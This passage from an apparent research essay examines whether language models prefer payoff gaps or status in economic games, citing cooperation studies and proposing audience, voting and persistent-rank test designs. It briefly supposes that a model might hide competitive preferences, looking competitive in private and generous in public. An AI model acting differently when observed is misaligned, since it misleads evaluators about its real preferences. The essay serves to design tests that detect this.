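| It miscalculates | changes unpredictably | changes unpredictably | changes unpredictably | probably makes more errors |

Models often play fairly in simple games, whatever the reason. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) found in *Benevolent Dictators?* that models playing the dictator game often showed a strong preference for fairness, but that the system prompt had a significant effect. Lu and colleagues varied the reward for joint cooperation in a sequential prisoner's dilemma from 45 to 75 points. GPT-4o cooperated on its opening move 88 to 100 percent of the time, with no clear trend. A player weighing its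 own points against fairness should respond to such changes, although rates this high leave little room for an increase.

In one study of repeated games, post-training made models less cooperative on average, which is hard to reconcile with the account that it makes them fair. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of seven model families: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a final version further trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. In the public-goods game with up to 40 past rounds visible, base models contributed 57 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 34 to 43 percent for the versions trained on examples and 31 to 42 percent for the final versions.

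Part of this difference may be noise in the base models' answers. Their contribution rate barely moved when the return on each contributed point halved from 0.8 to 0.4. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, their cooperation rate stayed between 53 and 54 percent at every payoff setting. A player that often answers at random would produce similar figures, so a base model that cooperates in half its answers doesn't necessarily have a moderate preference for cooperating. Randomness can't explain everything, though, since base models cooperated 86 to 87 percent of the time in a game where cooperating benefits a player only if enough others cooperate too.

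The effect of visible history is harder to explain as noise. When the models could see 40 past rounds instead of two, cooperation across six games fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 in the versions trained on examples and 11 in the final versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that post-trained models may withdraw cooperation more readily after a partner defects, or be slower to restore it, which is different from wanting to outscore the partner.

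In the one-shot public-goods game, by contrast, the final versions contributed about 9 percentage points more often than the versions trained only on examples, but this difference disappeared in repeated play. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a similar contrast when it tested how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted human choices. Base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons in multi-round bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and matrix games, while post-trained models won about four times as often as base models in one-shot games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes models towards what people ought to do, which is a good guide to human behavior mainly in simple situations.

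The results from Abels and colleagues fit this pattern, since their models valued both players' money equally in direct choices but mostly their own in the games. A post-trained model may treat an isolated allocation choice as a question about its values and a game as a task. If so, post-training is most likely to hide a competitive preference in the same choices that best separate own payoff from payoff gap. This is a good reason to include a free lead, a device and a base model in any allocation test that finds no positional preference.

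### Payoff gap and status

Even a model with a stable, positive γ in every game might have no concern for status in the human sense. A payoff gap is a difference between two numbers, and it exists whether or not anyone knows about it. Status depends on other people knowing roughly where someone stands and responding with respect, attention or deference.

An experiment on status therefore needs an audience. The tester could offer the same allocation choice in two versions, one where a group of other agents sees the final ranking and one where only the two players see it. The observers should not be able to affect anyone's points. A player who cares only about the gap would give up the same number of points in both versions, whereas a player who cares about status would give up more in front of the group. A model may behave as if researchers read everything it writes, so the prompt should mention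 the researchers in both versions or in neither.

People also give respect for reasons other than wealth, such as skill, courage and generosity. In the Harvard survey, position mattered most for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, which both depend on other people's opinions. A player can gain the group's respect by giving points away in public, even if they finish behind, and can lose it by destroying a rival's points to finish ahead. Someone who wants status could look competitive in private and generous in public, so a negative γ measured in front of an audience wouldn't rule out a concern for status.

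A game can separate esteem from points by letting observers vote for the player they most respect, with no reward for winning the vote. The tester could measure how many points the model gives up for each additional vote. If the model gives up points for votes even when this lowers its rank in points, it values something that γ doesn't measure. But it may treat votes as another score to maximize because it takes that to be the task.

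Caring about rank and caring about the gap can also lead to different preferences when there are more than two players. Suppose a model has 10 points and two others have 12 and 4. It can give up 1 point to remove 4 from either of them. Either choice raises its payoff by 1 point relative to the others' average, so a player who cares about that average gap has no preference between the targets. But the model moves from second place to first only if it removes the points from the leader. An envious player would also target the leader, so the tester still needs to compare public and private versions.

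Teo predicts that people depart from textbook play by at least half a standard deviation more when they face a named opponent than when they see only a group average. Concern for status would be one reason, since people usually compare themselves with particular colleagues, neighbors or friends.

Human status also lasts. After a promotion, others may treat a person differently for years. In most experiments on language models, rank disappears when the conversation ends. Abels and colleagues, for example, started every game from a fresh context. A model can't protect a reputation that nobody will remember, so testing for this part of status would require giving the model a persistent name and a record that carries over between sessions.

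A lasting rank creates a new problem because other agents may offer better deals to a highly ranked player. A model that cares only about its own points would then give up points for rank in order to earn more later. To remove this motive, the tester should fix the payoffs of every later session in advance, tell the model that its rank won't affect them, and check that it has understood. The model could then give up points in the first session to keep a title that other agents will see in the later ones.
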